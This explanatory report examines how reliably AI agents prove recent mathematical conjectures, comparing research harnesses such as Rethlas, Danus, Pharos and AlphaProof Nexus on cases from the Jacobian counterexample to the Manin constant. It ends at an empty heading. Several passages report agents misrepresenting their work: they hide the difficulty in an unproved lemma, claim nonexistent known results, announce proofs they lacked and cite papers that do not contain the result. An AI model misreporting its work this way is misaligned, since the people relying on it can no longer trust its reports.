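# Can AI agents reliably prove recent mathematical conjectures?

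## What is being asked of the agent, and what would count as reliable?

A mathematical conjecture is a precise statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved or refuted. Since 2025, mathematicians and AI laboratories have been giving conjectures to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run programs, search the literature and work on one problem for hours or days. Some runs have produced new theorems, while others have produced flawed arguments or correct answers to a question that the conjecture's author did not mean to ask. Whether agents prove conjectures reliably depends on how common each outcome is and on what the agent had to do.

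### Proofs, counterexamples and recent conjectures

A proof of a conjecture derives its conclusion from its hypotheses by valid steps, in every case the conjecture covers. It may use theorems already proved. No number of examples can replace a proof. In 1919, George Pólya asked whether, up to any bound above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats). This held for every bound anyone could check by hand, but C. Brian Haselgrove showed in 1958 that the statement is false. The first failure comes at 906,150,257.

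Refuting a conjecture takes only one counterexample, an explicit object that satisfies the hypotheses and violates the conclusion. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, has a counterexample short enough to print. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to a new point by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near a given point. If that determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the conjecture held, then another polynomial map undoes the first, so two different points can never land in the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reprinted it:

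(x, y, z) → ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), which a reader can confirm by hand. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Few proofs are this easy to check, since every step of a long argument has to be right.

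A research problem may also have no answer. For example, the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) lists this as one way research differs from competitions, where every problem has a solution and the syllabus is fixed.

A recent conjecture can be easier to settle than a famous one, but also easier to misread. Decades of failed attempts were some evidence that the famous Jacobian conjecture was hard, and everyone agreed on its wording. A conjecture in last month's preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) may have neither advantage. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gathered conjectures from preprints posted since February 2026. They observe that such conjectures include problems nobody has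 attempted and problems whose authors expect progress soon. The wording is also less settled, because a recent conjecture often depends on notation and assumptions from elsewhere in its paper, or on conventions that its authors omit because specialists know them. When Jenne and colleagues had a language model extract the context each conjecture needed, a second model often judged the extract insufficient, even after they revised the instructions and tried stronger models.

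### Models, agents and Lean

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that supplies tools and memory and controls what text the model receives at each step. For example, when the model outputs a request for a literature search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there.

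A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, writes programs by running commands and editing files on a computer. Mathematicians have also found uses for these agents. In the case study *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code a textbook proof of a graduate-level theorem in algebraic geometry and had it write a version that a computer could check.

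Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each logical step. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called formalisation. Lean's community library, Mathlib, held 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems in July 2026, according to *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1* (2026). A new formal proof can use any of these, but must supply whatever else it needs. The kernel checks the proof of the formal statement, which may not match the statement in the original paper.

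Running a model as an agent makes a large difference, at least for formalisation. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave models theorems from advanced textbooks and courses, with the informal proofs, and asked for Lean proofs. On 230 of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 6 times in a single reply without tools, and 163 times when it could run Lean, read the error messages and try again. Because the models were given the informal proofs, this comparison shows how much tools help in writing out a known proof in full detail, but not how much they help in discovering one.

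### Algebraic geometry as a test

Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that polynomial equations define, such as the circle x² + y² = 1. Geometers call the set of points that satisfy a system of such equations a variety. Merten (2025), in *Algebraic Geometry in Lean’s mathematical library mathlib*, describes how Alexander Grothendieck shifted the subject from studying this set of points to studying the algebra of functions on it. This leads to schemes, the more general objects that much of the modern field uses.

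A moduli space is a space whose points each stand for one geometric object of a given kind. For example, if two circles in the plane count as the same when one can slide onto the other, only the radius distinguishes them, so the moduli space of circles is the set of positive numbers. Over the complex numbers, a smooth, closed-up algebraic curve looks like the surface of a ball or of a doughnut with some number g of holes. For g of at least 2, the moduli space of such curves has dimension 3g − 3, so locally it takes three complex numbers to specify a curve with two holes and six for a curve with three. Geometers often add boundary points, which stand for certain pinched curves, so that the space has no missing edges. They can then study questions about one curve as questions about the shape of the whole space.

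Algebraic geometry is one of the three largest sources of the conjectures that Jenne and colleagues collected, along with combinatorics and number theory. It is also a demanding field in which to test an agent, partly because so much goes unstated. For example, the claim that every polynomial function on a connected variety is constant is true for "proper" varieties, which roughly means those with no points missing at infinity. It is false on the ordinary line, where the function x is not constant. If an author writes "variety" but means "proper variety", an agent can refute the statement with a trivial counterexample. In one case from the study, the reviewing model flagged a proposed counterexample as looking like "exploitation of a missing projectivity/properness hypothesis" (projectivity is a closely related condition).

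Definitions are another difficulty, because they build on one another. A workshop report from the American Institute of Mathematics records that by 2024 Lean had the basics, including schemes and sheaves (devices for tracking data attached to each part of a space). It still lacked much of what research papers use. Buzzard (2025), in *What definitions are missing in mathlib?*, called missing definitions a major bottleneck and listed moduli spaces in algebraic geometry among them. In February 2026 Commelin (2026), in *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, asked Buzzard to justify his estimate that about 1,000 definitions would be enough to state most current top-journal mathematics in Lean. Buzzard replied with a list he and his colleagues had drawn from about 250 recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*. It included the moduli spaces of smooth and of stable curves, algebraic stacks (a generalisation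 of schemes that moduli problems often need) and intersection numbers, which count the points where subspaces meet.

Several participants thought the estimate far too low, since one entry can require dozens of others. Buzzard himself traced a chain in a neighbouring field from "cuspidal automorphic representation" back through four intermediate notions to "unipotent element". Proving basic facts about an object can also be harder than defining it. David Holmes wrote in the same discussion that he had easily defined abelian schemes, a family of geometric objects with a built-in addition, but that it was much harder to prove that the addition does not depend on the order of the terms.

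Agents have since begun to write missing definitions themselves. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in the tests by Arnal and colleagues in November 2026, completed 281 of 341 tasks, and 73.3% of its accepted solutions introduced new definitions. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about fourteen million lines of Lean. A list of missing definitions from early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can formalise at the end of the year, though it still gives a fair idea of how much an agent has to get right before it can state a conjecture about moduli spaces in Lean.

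### Choosing, proving and writing

"AI solved a conjecture" can describe quite different divisions of labour between people and AI. Liu splits research into six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. For judging agents, the most important distinctions are between choosing a problem, proving or refuting a given statement, and writing a paper that others can use.

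People have usually chosen the problems. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. Choosing a good problem is a contribution in itself, but it also distorts the record, because nobody publishes a list of the choices that led nowhere. The mathematician Terence Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026).

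A finished paper also requires more than a solved problem. Liu describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, inside a harness called Rethlas, was given the definition of certain polynomials attached to matroids (combinatorial structures that abstract the idea of linear independence) and asked to prove or disprove that all their zeros lie on the negative real axis. The agent found an explicit counterexample in just under five hours and stopped there. Liu and a co-author, Ronnie Cheng, turned the construction into a general method and used it to refute a second published conjecture about the same polynomials, a connection the agent had not noticed.

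Reliability is easiest to measure for proving, because someone outside the experiment can fix the statements in advance and count how many the agent proves. An agent could do well on that measure and still be poor at finding questions worth asking.

### Four rates

Jenne and colleagues argue that a proposed result should be assessed for several things besides correctness, including its fidelity to the intended statement and its relation to existing literature. Taken in order, these criteria suggest defining reliability as a chain of four rates.

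The first rate is how often the agent offers a proof or counterexample rather than reporting that the problem remains unresolved. The second is how often an offered answer is correct for the statement as written. The third is how often a correct answer settles what the conjecture's author meant. Jenne and colleagues found a number-theory conjecture "refuted" by the trivial group, which has a single element, and another conjecture "refuted" by a graph with a single vertex. Such answers can be correct without resolving the author's question. The fourth is how often a correct and faithful answer is new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro succeeded on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to Liu, one of them had already appeared, with a solution, in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

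Each rate applies only to what passed the previous stage, so multiplying the four gives the exact overall rate without assuming they are independent. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Invented rate | Left from 1,000 conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent offers an answer | 80% | 800 |
| The answer is correct as written | 70% | 560 |
| It settles what the author meant | 60% | 336 |
| It is new | 50% | 168 |

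On these figures, an agent that answers four in five conjectures produces a new result for about one in six, even though each individual rate is at least one half.

Besides the product, it matters what share of the agent's answers are right, faithful and new. For this imaginary agent, the share is 168 in 800, or 21%. Suppose a more cautious agent, also with invented figures, answers only 200 of the 1,000 conjectures, and 162 of those answers are right, faithful and new. Its total yield is almost the same, but its share is 81%, which makes it far more useful to anyone who has to pay experts to read the output. A low first rate may therefore reflect good judgment, provided that the later rates are high.

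A result can meet all four conditions in the chain and still interest nobody. "Reliable" may also mean that the same agent gets the same outcome when it tries again, which the conditions don't cover. There is some evidence on this from formalisation. Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times each on 72 problems, and each model had the same outcome in all three runs on 69 of them. Discovery may well be less stable, because the agent has no known proof to follow.

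### From mid-2025 to late 2026

The landmarks below are successes, and people selected most of the problems, so they show how the upper limit of ability moved but give little evidence about the four rates. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which the problems had known answers. That October Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to try to prove that an optimisation method from 1983 always converges. According to Quanta Magazine, the model repeatedly gave him wrong proofs, and he fed the sound parts back to it until he had a proof some days later.

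In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished lemmas from their own research. By Liu's account, experts judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős on how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation of it. The Jacobian counterexample followed in July. In August, OpenAI published results by its then unreleased model Astra on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates.

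The scale of this work grew in the autumn of 2026. In September a large group of OpenAI's agents proved, in about 230,000 lines of Lean, that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. In October the company released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Laboratories have rarely disclosed how many problems they tried. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, but no conventional paper.

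## How does an agent get from a conjecture to a proof?

An agent working on a conjecture does much of what a mathematician does. It tries small cases, reads papers, splits the problem into parts, drafts lemmas, submits them to a referee and repairs what the referee rejects. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run short enough to follow from beginning to end. The team gave Rethlas, the harness that later refuted the matroid conjecture, an algebra question that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. Running on GPT-5.4, Rethlas found a counterexample in about 45 minutes.

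### One run, step by step

Anderson's question concerns rings, which are sets whose elements one can add, subtract and multiply. An ideal is a subset of a ring that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. For example, the even numbers are an ideal in the whole numbers. Each ring in the question has a single largest ideal m other than the ring itself, and the powers m², m³ and so on get smaller. For a chain of ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ …, let I be the part they all share. The ring is quasi-complete if, for every such chain and every k, some ideal in the chain lies inside I + mᵏ. It is weakly quasi-complete if this holds for every chain with I = 0. Anderson asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete.

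Rethlas had instructions to consider both possible answers. Its first searches found papers that list the question as open, and from these it worked out an easier target, a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. (A quotient is what remains of a ring after setting every element of some ideal to zero.) Such a ring would settle the question because it could not be quasi-complete. A chain of ideals in a quotient comes from a chain in the ring, so every quotient of a quasi-complete ring is at least weakly quasi-complete.

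Rethlas next searched for the statement that some weakly quasi-complete ring has a particular bad quotient, which would have answered the question. The search engine, Matlas, held about 13.6 million theorems, definitions and other statements from preprints. It represents each statement as a list of numbers, with similar lists for statements with similar meanings, and returns the statements whose lists are closest to the query's. For this query, it returned work on how a ring relates to its completion, a larger ring that includes limits missing from the original, much as the real numbers include limits missing from the fractions.

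With this material Rethlas drafted three plans. Plan A was to enlarge a known bad ring into a weakly quasi-complete one, and plan C was to combine a bad ring with a good one. Neither made progress after several attempts. Plan B was to control a ring's completion and then look for a bad quotient, but Rethlas had no specific ring to use. It then read further and found a theorem of Jensen that describes, under mild assumptions, which rings are completions of a ring with unique factorisation and one further technical property. Plan D used this theorem. Among power series in x, y and z with x² = yz, factorisation is not unique, since x·x and y·z are the same element. Jensen's theorem supplies a ring A that does have unique factorisation and has this ring as its completion. Some prime element a of A is then no longer prime in the completion, and setting a to zero gives the bad quotient.

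Rethlas wrote out the details, and its refereeing agent accepted the proof. A companion agent, Archon, later translated the proof into about 19,000 lines of Lean. Ju and colleagues remark that Jensen's theorem is hard to find without expertise in the area and does not look relevant at first. Much of Rethlas's contribution was finding that theorem and a ring to apply it to.

### The referee

Anderson's problem required only some of Rethlas's abilities. Its generating agent has a set of written instructions, called skills, and chooses among them as it works. One skill is to build toy examples that satisfy both the hypotheses and the conclusion, to see what the hypotheses contribute. Another is to look for counterexamples when a claim seems fragile. If every plan fails, several subagents work in parallel, each on one plan, with notes on the difficulties that all the plans ran into. If they fail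 too, the agent looks for an obstacle the failures have in common and plans again.

The generating agent keeps its context between rounds, including its partial progress and dead ends. The refereeing agent starts afresh with each draft. It receives only the draft and the references, and it returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and hints for repair. Rethlas accepts a proof only when both lists are empty. Liu compares this to journal refereeing, noting that authors tend to believe their own proofs and that asking a model to check its own work removes only some of the errors.

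A strict rule can also create an error. In a run on algebraic groups, Rethlas needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, but its instructions required it to quote the full statement of any result it cited. It instead cited a freely available survey, whose version of the theorem left out the part the proof needed. The conclusion was correct, but the citation did not support it.

### Why long proofs are hard

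What a model does at each step depends on its context window, the text it can attend to at once. Each search result, program output and failed attempt adds to that text. When the window fills up, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which may omit details that later turn out to matter.

An agent's performance can suffer well before its context window is full. Ju and colleagues noticed in long Archon sessions that a record of failed attempts made the agent give up sooner on difficult lemmas. They largely fixed the problem by adding a planning agent that starts with a fresh context and assigns small tasks.

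Rethlas has a related weakness because it keeps the whole argument in one document. The generating agent rereads all of it every round, including the proofs of lemmas for which it needs only the statements. Several agents also can't safely edit the document at the same time, so adding more agents doesn't help much.

### Danus and Pharos: research groups of agents

Danus replaces the single document with a graph of small results. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls each one a fact, meaning a statement with a proof that the referee has accepted. (The first author is Jihao Liu, while the Liu of the *Notes* is Shurui Liu, who helped build both Rethlas and Danus.) Arrows record which facts each proof uses. Three to nine workers, each essentially a Rethlas generating agent, try to add facts, loading only the existing facts they need. A main agent assigns the tasks and reads the logs but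 can't add facts, so its guesses about strategy can't enter the proof. Plans, counterexamples and dead ends go into a separate shared memory, which the workers may consult but not cite as proved. The run ends when the original statement, or its refutation, enters the graph.

The largest published Danus run concerned tangent classes of matroids, which extend a geometric construction to matroids that don't come from any geometry. Seven workers produced 3,157 facts in about five days, and the final theorem depends on 664 of them, in chains up to 54 facts long. A proof with this structure needs a very good referee, because if each of the 664 facts had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 800. When someone finds a false fact, Danus deletes it and everything that depends on it. In another run, it deleted 23 facts after human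 experts traced an error to a faulty definition in a published reference.

Pharos, from September 2026, keeps the fact graph, the workers and the separate referee, but rebuilds much of the rest for GPT-6 Astra. Danus consulted GPT-5.5 Pro on strategy every hour or two, but Pharos has no such consultant. According to Liu, Danus workers spent around ten minutes on each fact, while Pharos workers spend one or two hours on harder ones. Pharos workers may also run numerical experiments. The main addition is a "route board", where the main agent records every approach, its progress and what is blocking it. The main agent tries techniques already in the literature before inventing new ones.

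The best-documented Pharos run produced a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry, the Miyaoka–Mori criterion of 1986. A rational curve is the image of a line, with its point at infinity, under a non-constant algebraic map. The criterion says that if a curve C on a smooth projective variety has negative degree against the canonical class, a standard measure of the variety's curvature, then every point of C lies on a rational curve. The usual proof moves to number systems in which some prime p equals zero, uses the map x → xᵖ there, and carries the result back. *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (Guo and Xie, 2026) presents a proof that does not use these number systems. Liu describes it as a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which Shigefumi Mori proved in 1979 by the older method.

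The new argument starts at the points of C with truncated power series, s + B₁t + … + Bₖtᵏ, that satisfy the variety's equations up to order k. A degree calculation on the space of these series involves the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows without limit, so for large enough k the calculation yields a family of series whose higher coefficients are all zero. Each series in this family is a polynomial of such low degree that substituting it into the equations gives a polynomial of degree less than k. That polynomial vanishes up to order k, so it is zero. The truncated series therefore solves the equations exactly and gives a map from a line into the variety.

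Pharos took 19 hours and 57 minutes to find this proof, with seven workers and no human help beyond the problem statement. It began with seven routes, mostly from the literature, and split them into 30 sub-routes. The final proof uses four of Pharos's 273 verified facts. Pharos had the first after 1 hour 27 minutes and the second after 5 hours 42 minutes. The third came 14 hours later, and the theorem followed within 11 minutes. The run used a little less than two weeks' allowance on a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription.

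Guo and Xie had asked the Pharos team to include notes on approaches they already knew didn't work, but the notes were left out by accident, which everyone learned only later. After 19 hours, a progress report listed exactly those approaches, and Guo and Xie suggested stopping. The team continued because its rule was to do so while Pharos still identified a promising direction, and the run ended with a proof about an hour later. A second run with the notes took 11 hours and 38 minutes and reached essentially the same proof. The proof uses none of the directions suggested in the notes, but Pharos found counterexamples to them within the first hour and so located the real obstacle sooner. Some of the difference in time could be luck, since there was only one run of each kind.

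### Aletheia and AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's Aletheia also works in ordinary mathematical language. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier checks it and a Reviser corrects it, until the Verifier approves or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that they chose this design because a model could find flaws in its own solution when it checked the solution without the reasoning behind it. They suggest that the model may miss these flaws at first because training rewards confident guesses, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

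Aletheia often reports that it has failed. On an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. With the same base model, it did better than Deep Think, the system it is built on, at every amount of computation tested. Exercises have known answers, so these figures don't carry over to open conjectures, but they do show an agent answering fewer problems in exchange for accuracy. After training in web search, the model rarely invented papers, though it still attributed results to real papers that don't contain them. Running Python programs did little to reduce its calculation errors.

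AlphaProof Nexus, also from Google DeepMind, uses Lean in place of the referee. The user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go. Lean accepts the placeholder and checks the rest of the file. A model edits the file, Lean checks it after each turn, and any error message goes into the model's next turn. If a session ends with a "sorry" still in place, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. In the main experiment of *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), the agent stopped working on a problem after 3,000 unsuccessful sessions.

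In failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other cases, it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result when no such result existed. A referee reading ordinary prose might miss either problem, but Lean will not certify a proof that still contains a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. However, someone has to state the conjecture in Lean first, which for much of algebraic geometry means writing the definitions too.

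### The same model with and without a harness

Liu and the other developers of Rethlas, Danus and Pharos have compared their systems with the underlying models on several research problems. One of these, the cocharacter problem, led to the faulty citation. The question is whether two maps from the multiplicative group into an algebraic group must be conjugate over the original field if they become conjugate over a larger one. Rethlas proved that they must.

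| Problem | Model without the research harness | With the harness | Time with the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocharacters | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas, GPT-5.5: correct apart from one citation | 44 minutes |
| Matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished after two prompts | Rethlas, GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample | 4 h 59 min |
| Matroid tangent classes | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | Danus, GPT-5.5: proof | about 5 days |
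| Miyaoka–Mori criterion | GPT-6 Astra Pro with many rounds of expert guidance: no solution | Pharos, GPT-6 Astra: new proof | 19 h 57 min |
| Manin constant | GPT-6 Pro: proof after many rounds of guidance | Rethlas, GPT-6 Astra: proof from the statement alone | not published |

The pattern is striking, but for the left-hand column the developers mostly used the web interface, which is itself a general-purpose harness with search and code execution, rather than a bare model. In the first three rows, "Pro" and "Ultra" are also different settings from those the agents used, so the models are only roughly the same.

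The record of the Manin constant proof shows how much the choice of baseline matters. An elliptic curve over the rational numbers is a smooth cubic curve with a rational point. Each one has a map to it from a modular curve, whose points represent elliptic curves with some extra structure. There are two natural ways to choose a differential (roughly, something to integrate) on the modular curve, and they differ by a constant factor c. About 55 years ago, Yuri Manin conjectured that c is 1 or −1 when the map has the lowest degree available. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves this conjecture.

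The proof first treats the map as though it had a "c-th root". It shows that certain power series attached to this root have whole-number coefficients, then uses a recent result, the unbounded denominators theorem, to show that the root also comes from a modular curve. This implies that c is 1 or 2, up to sign, and a separate argument rules out 2.

Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, made the first attempt in October 2026 with GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. The agents announced a proof of the conjecture but had shown only that c divides the degree of the map. Zhuoni Chi took over and kept prompting. The agents made the breakthrough after Chi suggested looking at global properties, such as rational points, and said that proving c to be 1 or 2 would already be substantial progress. After more prompting, the agents ruled out c = 2.

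Nie then started a fresh session of Codex, an ordinary coding agent, from the point where only the weaker result was known. He told Codex that it had taken the wrong route and that a 22-page proof with a new idea existed, but he gave no mathematical hint and had not seen that proof himself. Codex found a cleaner argument. Shurui Liu later gave Rethlas only the statement, with a stricter referee called OSVerify, and Rethlas produced essentially the same proof.

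So a general-purpose agent could find the proof too, at least when it knew that one existed. In another test, Yiyang Wang first had Codex answer questions about a recent paper by Hongbo Yin that uses a similar method. Codex then reproduced the proof that c divides 2 from a single prompt. The logs of Nie's and Liu's runs show no sign that the agents read Yin's paper, but Chi and colleagues point out that the model might still have learned the method in training. It is fair to conclude that, on this problem, Rethlas removed the need for a hint in one run, a much smaller effect than the table suggests.

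### What a fair test would need

The harnesses' developers chose these cases, and Liu says that the *Notes* reflect a personal and biased view. In at least two cases, the developers took up the problem after a model had already failed on it. Ronnie Cheng had just finished a paper on tangent classes when he told Liu that GPT-5.5 Pro couldn't prove the main results, and Liu asked to try the problem. Guo and Xie had several unsuccessful conversations with AI systems before they approached the Pharos team. Choosing problems because the baseline fails on them biases the comparison in the harness's favor.

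The tangent-class experiment is nevertheless the most careful of the comparisons. Cheng withheld his paper so that no system could read it, and all the systems received the same prompt. With the same worker and referee models, Rethlas failed three times and Danus succeeded once. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how Danus organises the work. But Danus also had seven workers running for about five days, so part of the difference may be due to extra computation, and part to chance. If both systems had a 1 in 4 chance of success on each run, this result would occur about one time in ten.

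In a fair test, someone outside the project would fix the list of problems before anyone ran a model on them. Each system would use the same model, settings, access to the literature and budget, and would try every problem several times. The baseline should be a coding agent told to keep going, since that is what a mathematician would otherwise use. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and the developers would publish every failure. Further runs, each with one part of the harness removed, would show which parts help.

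### Which parts matter less as models improve

The full version of AlphaProof Nexus keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, has a cheaper model rank them by how promising they look, and can call AlphaProof, a specialised Lean prover. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared it with three simpler versions, which lacked some of these parts, on the nine Erdős problems that it had solved. The simplest version, in which separate copies of the model just work with Lean, also solved all nine. On the six problems whose costs are plotted in the main text, the full version was two to five times cheaper than the simplest on two and cost about twice as much on the other four.

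This comparison ought to favour the full version, because it covers only problems that version had already solved. The simple version might have solved others that the full one missed, but the experiment could not have shown this. When Tsoukalas and colleagues used smaller models in the simple version, it solved none of the nine problems. On these problems, a strong model with Lean's feedback mattered more than the full version's other components. The team had chosen the full design because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the work, and they expect its remaining advantage to shrink.

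Similarly, Liu reports that Danus now holds back stronger models, which do better with larger tasks than with a stream of small ones, and recommends it mainly for weaker or open-source models. Liu expects detailed instructions and retrieval tricks, which make up for a model's weaknesses, to become unnecessary. Liu expects separate roles and a limited context for each agent to last longer, since some proofs will always be longer than the context window. That is plausible, but the published comparisons do not test it, because nobody has reported running Pharos on the same problems without its separate referee or its fact graph.

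## What have agents proved when given little more than the problem?

Some users have let the model choose the problem as well as solve it. In July 2026 Matty Hempstead, an Australian computer science graduate, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Pro a link to a list of conjectures in graph theory, the study of networks of points joined by lines. Hempstead told it to "pick a conjecture that still isnt solved" and refute it with a counterexample, then took a nap. Zucker reports in *You Should Do a Breakthrough* that ChatGPT chose WOWII Conjecture 91, which had been open for about 22 years and was new to Hempstead, and found a counterexample.

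That single message still helped ChatGPT by supplying the list and specifying a search for a counterexample rather than a proof. A counterexample in graph theory is usually one specific network that a short program can test, so the user needs little expertise to check the answer. The story also spread because the attempt succeeded, and similar prompts may often have failed.

A day earlier Dmitry Rybin, who had recently finished a PhD, posted a counterexample to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which is about 30 years old. The conjecture is that for any plan that splits some shipments across several routes through a network, there is another plan that keeps each shipment on a single route, costs no more, and overloads each link by only a limited amount. In Rybin's network, one split plan costs 58, while every single-route plan within the permitted overload of 15 costs at least 60. Rybin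 sent GPT-5.6 Pro four messages. In the first, he asked for a counterexample among non-planar networks, which can't be drawn on paper without links crossing. In the other three, he offered no mathematical ideas and only told it to keep going until the counterexample was complete.

According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, serious mathematicians prompted nearly all of the year's striking results, because they knew what to ask and could recognise an answer. It gives one exception, Erdős problem 1196, where an amateur with school-level mathematics got a correct proof from an AI. Hempstead's counterexample is another exception, but a long proof is harder to recognise as an answer than a counterexample is.

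Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude, running in Claude Code, to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best bound of 41.6%.

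Claude's proof combines a recent series of papers by four number theorists with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Two of the subagents developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 looked for new ideas and found none. Another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress, but describes no run without them for comparison. Sumner could not have judged the proof himself. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians validated it, two outside experts examined it, and another staff member worked with Claude to produce a version in Lean.

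Sumner chose a famous problem, but Claude proved a different theorem. People chose the problems in the algebraic-geometry cases below, although in Schmitt's case a model suggested the answer before anyone had stated the conjecture.

### Schmitt's inequality

The best-documented case in algebraic geometry is Schmitt's *Extremal Descendant Integrals on Moduli Spaces of Curves* (December 2025), which records what each model did and marks the AI-written passages in a separate colour.

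A curve of genus g has g holes. The moduli space of such curves with n marked points, including its boundary, has dimension 3g − 3 + n. At each marked point, the curve has a cotangent line, a one-dimensional space that records possible rates of change there. As the curve varies, the cotangent lines at the i-th point form a family over the moduli space, and a class called ψᵢ measures how that family twists.

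The exponents e₁, …, eₙ are non-negative whole numbers that add up to 3g − 3 + n. Multiplying e₁ copies of ψ₁, e₂ copies of ψ₂ and so on gives a number called the descendant integral, D(e₁, …, eₙ). This intersection number can be a fraction because a curve with symmetries counts as only part of a point.

Schmitt asked which exponents make D largest and smallest when g and n stay fixed. D is largest when the exponents are balanced, so that no two differ by more than 1. It is smallest when one exponent equals the whole total, and that minimum is 1/(24ᵍ · g!).

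In genus 0, the maximum follows from a known formula, D = (n − 3)!/(e₁! ⋯ eₙ!). For example, with six marked points, the exponents (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) give D = 6, while (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) give D = 1. There is no such formula in higher genus, so the proof has to compare values of D without computing them.

### The log-concavity argument

GPT-5's proof looks at two marked points at a time. Keep all the other exponents fixed, and let q be the sum of the two that remain. Write S(t) for the value of D when the first point has exponent t and the second has exponent q − t. Swapping the labels of the two points does not affect the integral, so S(t) = S(q − t). The sequence is also log-concave, which means that

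S(t)² ≥ S(t − 1) · S(t + 1) for every t from 1 to q − 1.

This inequality comes from Khovanskii and Teissier's standard theorem about intersection numbers. The theorem applies to nef classes, which have degree at least zero on every curve in the space, and geometers already knew that the ψ classes are nef.

Since the values are positive, log-concavity means that the ratio S(t + 1)/S(t) never increases as t grows. By symmetry, the first ratio is the reciprocal of the last, the second is the reciprocal of the second-last, and so on. Each ratio in the first half of the sequence is therefore at least as large as its reciprocal, so it is at least 1. This means the sequence never decreases before the middle and, by symmetry, never increases after it.

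So if one exponent exceeds another by 2 or more, moving one unit from the larger to the smaller never lowers D. Repeating this balances the exponents, which proves the claim about the maximum. Moving units the other way, onto a single point, never raises D, which proves the claim about the minimum.

GPT-5's text assumes the values are positive without proving it. A second version of the proof in Schmitt's paper lists positivity as a separate condition and derives it from known recursive formulas.

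### A check in genus 2

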